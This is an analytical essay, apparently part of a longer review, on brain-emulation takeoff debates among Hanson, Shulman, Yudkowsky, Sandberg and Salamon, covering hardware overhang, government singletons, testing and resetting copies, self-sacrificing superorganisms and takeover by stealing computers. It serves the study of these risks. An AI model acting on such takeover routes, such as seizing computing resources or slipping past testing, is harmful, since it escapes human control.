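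Miller raised a different objection. A firm with a cheap emulation can get more from each dollar than a firm with only an expensive one, but investors will lend the second firm whatever it needs if they expect it to make a profit in the long run. Shulman replied that lenders need confidence in contracts and property. They could not collect a debt from a firm that had carried out an intelligence explosion, and approaching lenders might alert the government.

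The follower could find money, as Miller said, but it could not hire the same staff. At the wages above, a billion dollars would pay 10,000 human engineers for a year, if the follower could find that many. The leader could run 50,000 emulated engineers who already knew a working design. A fivefold advantage is useful but hardly decisive, and it grows only if those 50,000 can make the next copies much cheaper, so the outcome again depends on r. A firm that expected its costs to fall tenfold in a month would wait before selling, while one that expected slow progress and many leaks would sell at once.

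Yudkowsky said that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and concluded that most such bursts of improvement may be slow and that anyone expecting a fast one should give positive reasons.

### Seizure by a state

Shulman doubted that a private firm would get to make this choice. He expected emulations to drive wages below what a human needs to live on, upset the military balance and soon outnumber biological people. Any American or Chinese president who understood this would, he thought, nationalise the firm. He thought governments were less likely to knowingly leave such a project in private hands than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

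In Shulman's version of a government project, officials would scan only loyal experts. They could test copies of these experts to destruction, and regularly restore the working copies from saved versions to keep their values from drifting. Shulman's later paper describes tests that include staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. With enough loyal copies doing research at very high speed, the government could extend its control to the rest of the planet. Shulman called the result a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with one decision-maker at the top.

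Hanson thought this was paranoid. He argued that copies of one person might not stay united, since twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions. He also said that nuclear weapons are only good for war, while firms and countries would adopt emulations to lower costs, as they adopt other technologies. War, he added, is rare and getting rarer. Shulman replied that he was not calling for a war and would prefer treaties with inspections. He argued that selfish rulers hold back from abusing people partly because they can trade with them or tax them, a reason that would disappear once humans' labour was worth less than their upkeep.

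In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), Shulman argued against Hanson using the emulation economy that Hanson himself had described. In his example, one of Google's server farms runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all specialising in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, do the work for less, and Google prepares to evict the Alices from their hardware. To the Alices, this means the death of millions of people very like themselves, and most other emulations can expect the same treatment before long.

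If the Alices fight, they might seize property, including that of the biological humans whom Hanson expected to live off their investments. If they don't resist, somebody has found a very effective way to control emulations, and Shulman argued that a government could use the same methods to build a singleton.

Hanson replied in a post, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", noting that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He suggested that owners could prevent a revolt by offering evicted copies a cheap retirement at slow speed, introducing new versions gradually, or making other copies of Alice responsible for switching her off. He said that the power to repossess an emulation's body, as lenders now repossess cars, was far from enough to create a totalitarian world government.

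Hanson was right that evicting tenants takes less control than ruling the world. But he also proposed training only emulations that had never joined a revolt, even a simulated one. A government could use the same tests to choose its soldiers, so this suggestion supports Shulman's argument.

### An expensive first copy

Shulman's covert project depends on the rest of the world not noticing. Miller, in *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008), gave a reason to expect plenty of warning. The people who made the first emulation would be famous forever, so rich individuals and firms would be willing to lose a lot of money on it. Miller estimated that a group with $300 million could get the use of about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours by renting computers when demand was low instead of buying them.

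Miller guessed that the first emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. A thousand hours of computing would then give it about a hundred hours of experience, enough to prove that it works but not enough for it to pay for itself. At that speed, matching a human worker would take $30 billion worth of hardware. To do the same with $30,000 worth, the price of computing would have to halve about twenty times, making it a million times cheaper. If each halving took two years, this would take forty years. Hanson's easy savings in software might account for half of the halvings and cut the wait to twenty years.

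Everyone would know that emulations were coming, and Miller thought this expectation would "radically change the world" years before emulations dominated the economy. He thought governments would spend trillions of dollars on their own projects. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to go slowly and safely. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to win, but he doubted it because China was growing so fast.

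Early warning would make it hard for a firm to work in secret, as one does in the scenario Shulman himself called absurd. It would also weaken Hanson's picture of a mostly commercial race, because the best-funded competitors would be governments with little reason to sell. Hanson objected that nobody would have to treat it as a race, which is true, but any government that did would put pressure on the others to follow.

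### Why Yudkowsky expected designed AI to jump further

Yudkowsky accepted Shulman's argument that a lead could keep growing, but he thought an economy of emulations was mostly "more of the same but faster". An emulation is still a human mind, with human drives and weaknesses, and its owners would struggle to improve a brain they did not understand. He expected emulations to resent being exploited and did not believe they would quietly serve slower biological owners for even a week.

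A designed AI could change how it thinks. Yudkowsky described several layers, each shaping the ones below it. Evolution wired the human brain, which gives people their basic methods of thinking. They use these to develop skills such as scientific method, which lead to knowledge about the world, which they apply to particular problems. People can improve their skills and knowledge, but they can't rewire their brains, and evolution does so very slowly. Engelbart's mouse didn't change its users' brains, but Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

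His main analogy for a sudden jump was the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies down if it causes fewer. Fermi's team raised the number to 1.0006, and the neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes. In the 28 minutes they ran the reactor, the intensity would have grown by a factor of about 16,000. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died down, although the reactor would have looked almost the same.

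Yudkowsky also gave examples of self-improvement that stopped. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can be run on itself. In his simplified calculation, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to look for more improvements. Later passes bring the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but never past 25%. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules, including its rules for rewriting rules. It became champion of a war game called Traveller and then ran out of improvements, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, which for him meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve.

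The reactor shows that a small change can have an abrupt effect, but not whether AI research has such a threshold or where it lies. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of uranium and graphite would be enough. Yudkowsky had no similar calculation, and he conceded that self-improvement would be less regular than a reactor because each improvement has to be new. The threshold in Shulman's model is also different. A compiler with only one trick eventually stops improving, whereas a million researchers with r well below 1 keep learning but take longer over each doubling.

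Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make Hanson's emulations a thousand times cheaper without understanding the brain well enough to upgrade it or to write an AI from scratch. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably simulate far more detail than necessary. This partly answers the objection, since engineers could simplify their model of a neuron without learning how neurons produce thought. But once they had removed the unnecessary detail, they would need the understanding Yudkowsky described to cut costs further.

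Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether such improvements would spread. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans cannot install a better algorithm in their own cortex, so a designed AI could surpass people as people surpassed chimpanzees. Hanson asked why the improvement would not soon spread to other AIs, and why the AI that made it would fight rather than trade. Emulations might be an intermediate case. Shulman noted in his later paper that some software changes might work only on emulations of the person they were developed for, while others would also work on unrelated emulations.

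Shulman suggested in the comments that emulations could build the designed AI themselves. He imagined an expert who studies for a hundred years in eight hours of ordinary time, then splits into a million copies that each run a thousand times faster than a human. The copies could experiment on working emulations to learn how minds work. Hanson said that he had deliberately left other kinds of machine intelligence out of his scenario, and that his experience in AI had convinced him that reorganising minds would be very hard. But in one month, Shulman's copies would do about 83 million researcher-years of work, far more than people had put into AI by 2008.

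## Which technology arrives last, and why that decides how sudden emulation would be

Shulman's covert project could get ahead of its rivals only if it had enough computers to run a million emulated researchers. Whether it could afford that many when the first person was emulated would depend on which technology had arrived last. Hanson assumed in 1994 that fast hardware would already exist when the neuron models were ready. But if computers arrived last, the first emulation would probably occupy the best machine its makers could buy.

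### What the 2008 roadmap asked for

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing to discuss what brain emulation would require. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which divides the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model.

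The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the workshop settled on a scan that resolves blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A brain of 1.2 litres contains about 10^21 such blocks, and at one byte per block the images would fill a billion one-terabyte drives. Electron microscopes could already resolve this much detail, but only in small pieces of tissue. To scan a whole brain, technicians would have to slice it up and keep track of each fibre from one slice to the next. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the chemical state of a synapse.

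Translation means tracing the fibres, identifying the types of cells and synapses, and estimating from their appearance how each behaves. In 2008, two decades after mapping the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, biologists still lacked detailed measurements of how its neurons behave electrically, probably because the neurons are so small.

Some of the detail in a brain may not matter. Someone who emulates an old computer can copy what happens to its bits and ignore the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom called this "scale separation", and whole brain emulation is feasible only if brains have it too. In turbulent water, by contrast, small swirls keep changing the large ones, so nobody can leave them out. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum mechanics. Most of the workshop expected the right level to be one of these:

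- a spiking network, which tracks when each neuron fires and the state of its synapses
- electrophysiology, which adds voltages, currents and the channels that carry them
- the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of chemical messengers and other small molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations a second if the simulation modeled a spiking network, 10^22 if it modeled electrophysiology and 10^25 if it modeled the metabolome. The highest figure is ten million times the lowest. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, closing that gap would take about 46 years, so two people who agreed about everything else could still disagree by decades about when computers would be ready.

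The roadmap also gives a reason to expect that computing won't arrive last. Computer makers improve their products for millions of customers outside brain research. Microscopes and neuron models depend on research grants, and few people outside the field need software that identifies every synapse in a brain. A rich investor who arrives late could also buy more microscopes or processors more easily than an understanding of neurons.

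### How a delay turns into copies

If computing power comes last, scientists already have the scans and neuron models, and have probably emulated smaller animals. Anyone can use the falling price of computers to estimate when a human emulation will follow. The first one is slow and expensive, like the one Miller imagined thinking at a tenth of human speed, and copies become common only as hardware gets cheaper.

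If scanning comes last, people can measure progress by how much brain tissue microscopes scan each year, though the final stretch may be short. A commenter under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* noted that the Human Genome Project spent most of its time improving its technology, then sequenced the largest share of the genome in its final year. If scanners doubled their output every year, a project that had finished 1% of a brain would complete the rest in less than seven years. Hanson thought that scanning coming last could also leave most jobs to copies of the first few people scanned.

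If neuron models come last, emulators get the largest hardware overhang. Suppose that in 2040 a $1 million computer could run one emulation at human speed, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the neuron models aren't ready until 2060, $1 million will by then buy enough computing power for 2^10, or 1,024, emulations. A firm with $1 billion could start with about a million emulated workers, or with a thousand who each think a thousand times faster than a person (if the simulation can be split among enough processors). If computing power per dollar doubled every four years instead, $1 million would buy only 32 emulations in 2060.

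A shortage of computing power does not guarantee a slow transition, however. A government that raised its budget from $1 million to $1 billion would immediately gain as much computing power as twenty years of ordinary progress would have given it. The first emulation might also be more detailed than necessary, as Hanson expected. Two people at the workshop thought the first emulations might have to track individual proteins, but later ones could manage with voltages or even just spikes. On the roadmap's estimates, an emulation based on electrophysiology would need a thousandth of the computing power of one based on the metabolome. If researchers discovered soon after the first success that the simpler version worked, they would suddenly create an overhang.

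### Why a late takeoff might be sharper

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) applied similar reasoning to AI designed from scratch. They examined an argument that several AI researchers had used to predict human-level AI before 2060. The argument assumes that computers more powerful than a brain will become cheap within several decades, and that programmers will then probably need at most two more decades to write the software. Critics, including Chalmers, usually attacked the assumption about software.

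The evidence partly supported the critics. Sandberg (2010) wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better hardware had helped with chess and computer vision, but better software often produced larger jumps. Sandberg suspected that AI progress depended on rare ideas and on experiments that had to be done in sequence, so adding researchers would help little.

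Shulman and Sandberg start from the premise that more hardware speeds up an intelligence explosion, because the AI's owners can run more copies, faster copies or a larger version. If hardware has been the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI on about the largest computer they can afford. They will have little capacity left for copies, so at first the explosion can go only about as fast as hardware improves. If software has been the obstacle, hardware will have passed the necessary level years earlier, and the owners can run many copies at once. Someone who is optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gentle takeoff, and a pessimist a late and sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

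The brain might take more computing power than people expect, or progress in chips might stall, and hardware would then arrive last. If AI came late because its development required a long sequence of experiments, the same need might slow research by its copies, although faster copies would finish the thinking between experiments sooner. Even if AI came early, its takeoff might not be gradual, because developers now use far more computing power to train a large AI model than to run one copy of it. A project that has strained its budget to build a model can therefore still run many copies as soon as training ends.

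Sandberg feared a late breakthrough because years of disappointing results would have persuaded most people to stop preparing for one. He considered slowing Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing, but doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested speeding up work on scanning and neuroscience so that emulation arrived while computers were still too weak to run many copies. This plan could fail if the neuroscience proved too hard. Sandberg warned that "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too," since computers would keep improving while researchers were stuck.

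### Sandberg's simulation

Four years later Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each order was. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew random values for everything he was unsure about, worked out when emulation would arrive, and repeated this 100,000 times. His assumptions were:

- **Detail:** the necessary level is usually close to electrophysiology, give or take one level.
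- **Budget:** a project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing.
- **Computing:** value for money follows a curve that fits past data and eventually levels off.
- **Scanning:** serious work starts at a random date within thirty years and takes about a decade.
- **Neuroscience:** work starts on the same date as scanning, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of thirty years.

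Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three inputs is ready:

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In 20% of the runs, computers never became good enough for emulation. Among the others, half had emulation before 2064 and only 2.4% before 2040. Computing came last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg measured the overhang by counting how many emulations $1 million would run on the day the first one arrived, since he thought emulations would start to compete with human workers at roughly that price. When computing came last, the number was always between 0.001 and 1, because the project had just spent between $1 million and $1 billion on a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the densest half of the results stayed below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16, which is more than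 a million copies for every person alive.

Sandberg did not know how plausible such cases were. They occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and neuroscientists discover this very late. They also rely on forecasts of computing power for the end of the century, which are close to useless. For 2100, the model's 90% range ran from about 10^9 to 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar.

He also ran the model with an older set of data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with a purely exponential curve.

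| Forecast of computing power | Half of arrivals before | Middle half of arrivals | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Computing in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% |
| Nordhaus data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience in 51%, computing in 32% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually computing |

Although an exponential curve has no ceiling, it delays emulation by about fifty years because it follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Computers then take longer to become good enough, and the overhang is usually small. Sandberg wrote that the alternative forecasts did not change his conclusions drastically, but they do change his conclusion about how sudden emulation would be. Under the exponential curve, emulation would probably arrive late and gradually, a combination he had found hard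 to defend in 2010.

The model probably exaggerates the largest overhangs because it samples the date for computing independently of the dates for the other technologies. In practice, cheap computers let neuroscientists test more models of neurons, and Sandberg suggested that a better version of the model would let scanning and neuroscience speed each other up. The model also ignores the cost of energy. In most runs, the first emulation used much more power than a biological brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production. That cost would especially hold back early emulations. Later ones would benefit from more efficient computers, which would add to the overhang.

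Sandberg recommended taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs were his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing that the guesses that matter for suddenness are how quickly computing improves and how long neuroscience takes.

### Whether smaller brains would give warning

Hanson wanted computing to come last. In a blog post, *Bad Emulation Advance*, he complained that DARPA, the American military's research agency, was funding special computing hardware instead of models of cells. He argued that a sudden insight into how cells work could start the transition without warning and leave both the losing teams and the workers they had hoped to replace far behind.

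A commenter asked why scanning mattered, since anyone who could model a brain in such detail would not need to copy one. One reason to scan a trained adult is that a brain built from general knowledge would have no skills. But at a thousand times human speed, such a brain could go through twenty years of upbringing in about a week, if it had teachers who could keep up. A large overhang would therefore make scanning a trained adult less important.

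Hanson's argument persuaded the opening contributor to a 2014 forum thread, *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, to pledge $250 to OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans* in software. Another contributor thought that such work would lead to a very gradual transition, and added that the sooner cell models advanced, the weaker the hardware they would run on. That is a good reason to fund cell models early, but it doesn't guarantee that they will arrive early. Others in the thread worried that the same research would help people build neuromorphic AI.

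Researchers would presumably emulate small brains before trying a human one. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones run from a worm to a snail or an insect, then to mice, larger mammals and people. If an animal can learn, researchers could train it before the scan and check whether the copy remembered. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years.

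How much warning people would get from an emulated mouse depends on which technology is still holding back human emulation. A person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse's 70 million. If computing is the obstacle and its cost rises in proportion to the number of neurons, hardware has to double about ten times between the mouse and the human, which takes twenty years on a fixed budget. A government willing to spend a thousand times more could skip almost all of that wait. If neuron models are the obstacle, computers powerful enough to emulate a human may already be in use when the first mouse is emulated. The remaining work would be to scan a larger brain and model any features specific to human neurons. People might get a few years' notice, but that would not reduce the overhang in computing power.

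*Why do you expect “foom” from brain emulation, though?* predicts a much less impressive start, in which the first "upload" would be "a simulated epileptic seizure" pieced together from samples of several brains. Researchers would gradually refine it into something with minor abilities, running slower than a real brain and costing more per day than the most expensive film star.

Early emulations may well be that bad, but gradual improvement in the laboratory need not change the economy gradually. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, an emulation must first produce ordinary brain activity such as deep sleep. Later stages require a full human capacity to learn, then a particular person's memories and skills, and eventually the ability to do all the tasks of a job. An emulation that could only sleep could not do paid work. Neuroscientists could make steady progress for ten years without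 affecting the labour market, while hardware kept getting cheaper.

A commenter under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* pointed out that researchers who understood part of the brain could reproduce some of its abilities or build neuromorphic AI, perhaps long before an emulation was cheap enough to replace a worker. The commenter still thought emulation was unusually likely to cause a big jump if it happened, but somewhat unlikely to happen at all, because AI would advance quickly as people learned from the brain. So emulation would be sudden only if neuroscientists understood neurons well enough to copy a brain but still understood too little about thought to build anything useful from that knowledge.

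## Whether emulations would be understandable and sympathetic, and for how long

If neuroscientists learned to copy a brain before they understood thought, the first emulations would be minds that nobody had designed or could fully explain. But they would be human minds, which people deal with all their lives. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed using emulations as a base for building safer AI. She thought that AI designed from scratch could have almost any goals, and that most ways of reshaping the world to suit a powerful AI would kill us. A copy of a particular person would at least start with that person's goals.

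Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design advanced AI, simulated researchers can do it faster, so emulations would lead either to advanced AI or to a permanent halt in research. She thought the present was unstable too. Both situations end in extinction, totalitarian rule, or an intelligence explosion, whether controlled or uncontrolled. Emulation helps if it improves the odds of a good ending, and Salamon thought it probably would. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she mentions an informal poll in which the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop agreed, though people who attend such workshops are not a random sample.

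### Predicting a copy

Part of the appeal of emulations is that people could prepare before the technology existed. Psychologists already know something about who keeps promises and who abuses power, so a project could choose whom to scan and design the rules the copies would live under.

The project could then test the copies repeatedly without their remembering earlier tests, as a person would. A tester could save an emulation's state, offer it a bribe, then restore the saved state and offer a larger one, and the emulation would think it was hearing the first offer. After enough trials, the tester could give a copy started from the same saved state a narrow job and expect few surprises. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it.

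Suppose a copy passes 1,000 varied tests without a betrayal. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of betrayal in such situations could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a million copies each facing one such situation would commit about 3,000 betrayals. The tests also measure the person only as they were when the state was saved. They are a poorer guide to how the same person would act after ten years in the job, or after guessing that a bribe is a test.

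*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter about which technologies should come first, adds that people would have much less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and that designers could build an AI specifically to be understood. Developers have not built today's large networks that way, so the second point is weaker now than when Bostrom made it.

### Whether the copy would mean well

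An emulation might do its job well without keeping the original person's values. A firm that uses one to prepare tax returns will check the returns, but it might not notice or care if the copying process damaged the emulation's capacity for sympathy. Bostrom therefore thought that copying human values might require a more faithful emulation than copying useful skills.

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations concerned with AI risk, feared an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that are not quite human. He raised this concern at a workshop of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, as Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Losing part of their humanity might even give emulations an advantage, and then competition would favour the less faithful copies.

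Even a perfect copy of a person might not be very nice, because people often aren't. Salamon illustrated this with a picture of marching soldiers. A commenter under *Superintelligence 27* suggested elephants as a gentler model, since they are intelligent and neither hunt nor make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people a year.

A project could choose a kind person to scan, but that person would have been kind while living among equals and answering to neighbours and the law. Nobody has seen how such a person behaves with a million copies of themselves, running a thousand times faster than everyone else. If scanning destroys the brain, the first volunteers will also be people willing to take an enormous risk, whereas Salamon hoped emulations would be more cautious than humans because they might live for ever.

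### A four-year lead

Salamon compares the race to build emulations to the race to build a nuclear bomb, which the United States won by four years. If a project with a similar lead had enough hardware to run emulations a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to make advanced AI safe before a rival caught up. At a hundred times human speed, they would have 400.

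This depends on a large hardware overhang and on keeping the lead. If computing power arrived last and the first emulations ran at a tenth of human speed, a four-year lead would give each of them less than five months of experience. Even with the overhang, a rival that stole the program after one year would cut the head start from 4,000 years of experience to 1,000.

Fast emulations would not make ordinary computers any faster, so a program that takes a day to run would seem to take nearly three years to someone thinking at a thousand times human speed. Salamon saw this as an advantage. She cited Yudkowsky's joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Computers improve while human brains stay the same, so people can use more and more brute-force computation for each hour of thought. An emulation speeds up along with its computer, so computers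 get no faster relative to its thinking, and it has more time to keep track of any AI program it is experimenting with.

The same delay would hinder safety research that depends on experiments. The emulations would have 4,000 years to think but only four years' worth of computing. The extra thinking time would help enormously if making AI safe is mostly a matter of mathematics, but much less if researchers have to train large systems and see what goes wrong.

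Speed would help more directly with supervision. A human has almost no time to react to an AI that acts for one second, but an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have the equivalent of nearly 17 minutes. Many copies could also watch at once. Salamon listed this among the ways emulations could make later, less human-like AI easier to control.

### How a copy could stop being human-like

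Salamon warned that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them. She compared a brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. Researchers could still try many random changes and keep whichever made the copy cleverer, as evolution did. But a change that made the copy cleverer could also make it less compassionate, and a test of cleverness would not detect this. Most changes would make the copy worse, so researchers would create many disturbed minds before finding each improvement. An emulation that agreed to run such experiments on copies of itself would probably not be squeamish.

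Instead of editing copies, a project could return them to a saved state. An emulation might do this voluntarily to recover its most productive mood, and Salamon noted that Big Brother could do it to keep everyone's goals in place. Resets keep the original's values from drifting, but they also remove one of the safeguards people have against each other. If a copy works for a cruel employer and decides on Thursday that the work is wrong, the employer can restore the copy from Monday, who has no objection. As in Hanson's forecast, lenders and employers would also keep choosing the most willing copies, so the emulations people met might all be faithful copies and still be nothing like the population they came from.

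Isolation would affect even a copy that nobody edited, reset or selected. For an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, waiting one minute for a human's answer would feel like almost 17 hours, and waiting while a human slept for eight hours would feel like eleven months. Fast emulations would get their friendships, habits and opinions almost entirely from each other. This wouldn't necessarily drive them mad, since people lived in small bands for most of human history. But after 4,000 subjective years they would be as far from their human sponsors as people today are from the Bronze Age, and nobody knows what a single mind would be like after even two centuries.

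Resets could limit this drift, but they would also lose much of the benefit of speed. A researcher reset every month never learns anything that takes longer than a month. A project might compromise by starting a fresh copy every 40 subjective years, so that 4,000 years became a hundred careers in a row. Each copy would begin with the original's values, but it would also read its predecessors' writings, which could still drift from one copy to the next.

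### Why selection might favour superorganisms

Copying an emulation would cost little, so one that accepts deletion would be worth more to an employer than one that doesn't. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that this would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group.

The simplest advantage comes from the difference between people's best hours and their average ones. Suppose an emulated programmer fixes ten faults in the best hour of the day but averages four an hour over the full day, including sleep. A firm could save the programmer just before that hour, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start again. The same computer would produce two and a half times as much work, but the firm would delete 8,760 copies a year. If a job took more than an hour to learn, the firm could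 let a copy learn it and then start later copies from that saved state.

Shulman expected larger gains from experiments in education. A superorganism could teach a million copies by a thousand different methods, keep the best student as the starting point for the next round and delete the others. It could do the same with simulated drugs or surgery. An emulation that cared about its own survival would object to being deleted.

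Shulman did not think such people would be hard to find. He cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought you die. Someone with the first view might regard deletion as losing a day's memories. Others might believe deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier does. Shulman thought such a soldier might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies carried on. Training could strengthen this attitude. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another, because a quarrel between them would harm someone it cared about.

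Competition would then favor the more productive groups. Once wages have fallen to the cost of computing, a group that gets 20% more work out of each computer can offer 20% more rent, which its rivals can't match. The group could also keep its improvements to itself. A company that sells a better emulation needs courts to stop its customers from copying it, but members of a superorganism can agree to limit how many copies they make of themselves and to spend the profit on more experiments.

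A country could ban all this, but Shulman expected a ban to put it at a disadvantage. Suppose two economies start the year at the same size. One doubles every four weeks, and the other permits superorganisms and doubles every three. After a year, the second is about twenty times as large. Shulman also imagined a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who value their own lives would see a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would treat the losses like its routine deletion and replacement of members. If the survivors could double their numbers every month, they would make up the loss in a little over three months, although the retaliation would presumably also destroy factories and power stations they needed.

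He thought superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one trusted person, replace each copy after a short shift, and if necessary assign one to every resident. It could use this power to uphold a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

Two governments that distrusted each other could also use copies to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute members to a joint inspection team, which would run inside a program whose code both sides could read. The inspectors could look anywhere but could send out only short public messages, which leave little room for hidden codes. Both sides would then restore the inspectors to their saved states, so they could not take military secrets home. Human inspectors can't offer that guarantee. Shulman thought the method might eventually join many superorganisms into a single world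 authority.

He thought this made a bad singleton more likely but reduced the danger from unlimited competition, in which emulations adopt any change that raises output, even one that risks insanity or a change of values. He feared such a population could end up with nothing earlier humans or emulations would have thought worthwhile. He therefore recommended carefully choosing, testing and raising the earliest emulations, so that the superorganisms descended from them would keep some human values.

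### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that winning systems in nature and business share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. For example, the parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species, and a team agrees more than a nation. If sharing values helped as much as Shulman supposed, Hanson would expect it to be more common already. Emulations might make sharing values easier, but he thought that would justify only somewhat larger groups than today's, not a single worldwide one.

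He also questioned how a group of copies would keep the same values. Shulman seemed to him to treat a mind's values as a small file that can be copied into every part of a system, but they may be bound up with everything else the mind has learned. When copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. If the group avoids this by using only short-lived copies of one central emulation, it loses much of what they learn, because nobody knows how to merge a copy that has become a good surgeon with one that has become a good engineer. An emulation of average ability at every task might be much worse at each than a specialist.

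Hanson suspected that testing and selecting for much more loyalty would also make minds less agile, because evolution and culture have long shaped people to be loyal members of teams. He thought ordinary property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. People willing to accept such terms are probably easier to find than people devoted to a group. The group would need property rights anyway to protect itself from other people's copies, and could apply the same rules internally with little extra effort.

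Shulman's paper partly answers the point about specialists, because a group can save a separate state for every trade. But each specialist would need years of training before its state was saved, and its values could change in that time. In a later online discussion, Shulman told a critic that he thought emulation probably wouldn't come first, and that he had been asking what would follow if it did. When the critic suggested that a world authority might stop any group from growing too large, Shulman answered that an authority strong enough to do that would itself be a singleton.

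Hanson conceded that all the workers in a trade might be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that such copies would find it a little easier to agree. His evidence about scale is good, but no past nation or species could reset its members to an earlier state. Resets are most useful in jobs that require little new learning. A guard or an inspector can start every shift from the same saved state, but a scientist who did so would make no progress. Hanson may therefore be right about most of the economy, while Shulman is right about armies and police, and a group that controlled those would not need to win in every other trade.

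### Stolen computers and open code

A careful project can choose, test and supervise its emulations only while it controls them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if computer owners can effectively enforce their right to their machines' processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

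An emulation needs processing time to run, so a thief who takes over a computer gains room for another worker, who can help take over the next one. If a group began with 1,000 stolen computers and doubled that number every week, it would have about a billion after twenty weeks. Stealing emulations would also undo the precautions described above, because a thief could run a well-tested, kind emulation in secret, edit it, and restore it whenever it refused an order.

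Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that publishing emulation technology makes it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but that openness may be more dangerous than secrecy if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They thought there were reasons to expect that the computers could be secured, and tentatively favoured open research and open-source software.

That advice is hard to combine with Salamon's four-year lead. Openness means many groups get emulations at about the same time, which prevents any of them from dominating but also eliminates the leader's 4,000 years. A single cautious project would keep those years, but everyone else would have to trust it. Someone who fears an accident with advanced AI more than a tyrant has reason to prefer the lead, and otherwise to prefer openness.

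Eckersley and Sandberg also agreed with Sandberg's earlier argument that emulation is safer if it comes while computers are slow. They added, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. If a hundred people's scans were waiting when the models first worked, no single person's copies would be the only emulations in the economy.

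### The second transition

Emulations would have to be safe enough to live with and also make the later arrival of advanced AI safer. Bostrom called the change from a world with emulations to one with AI far beyond human ability the "second transition". The risk from this transition adds to the risk from emulations themselves.

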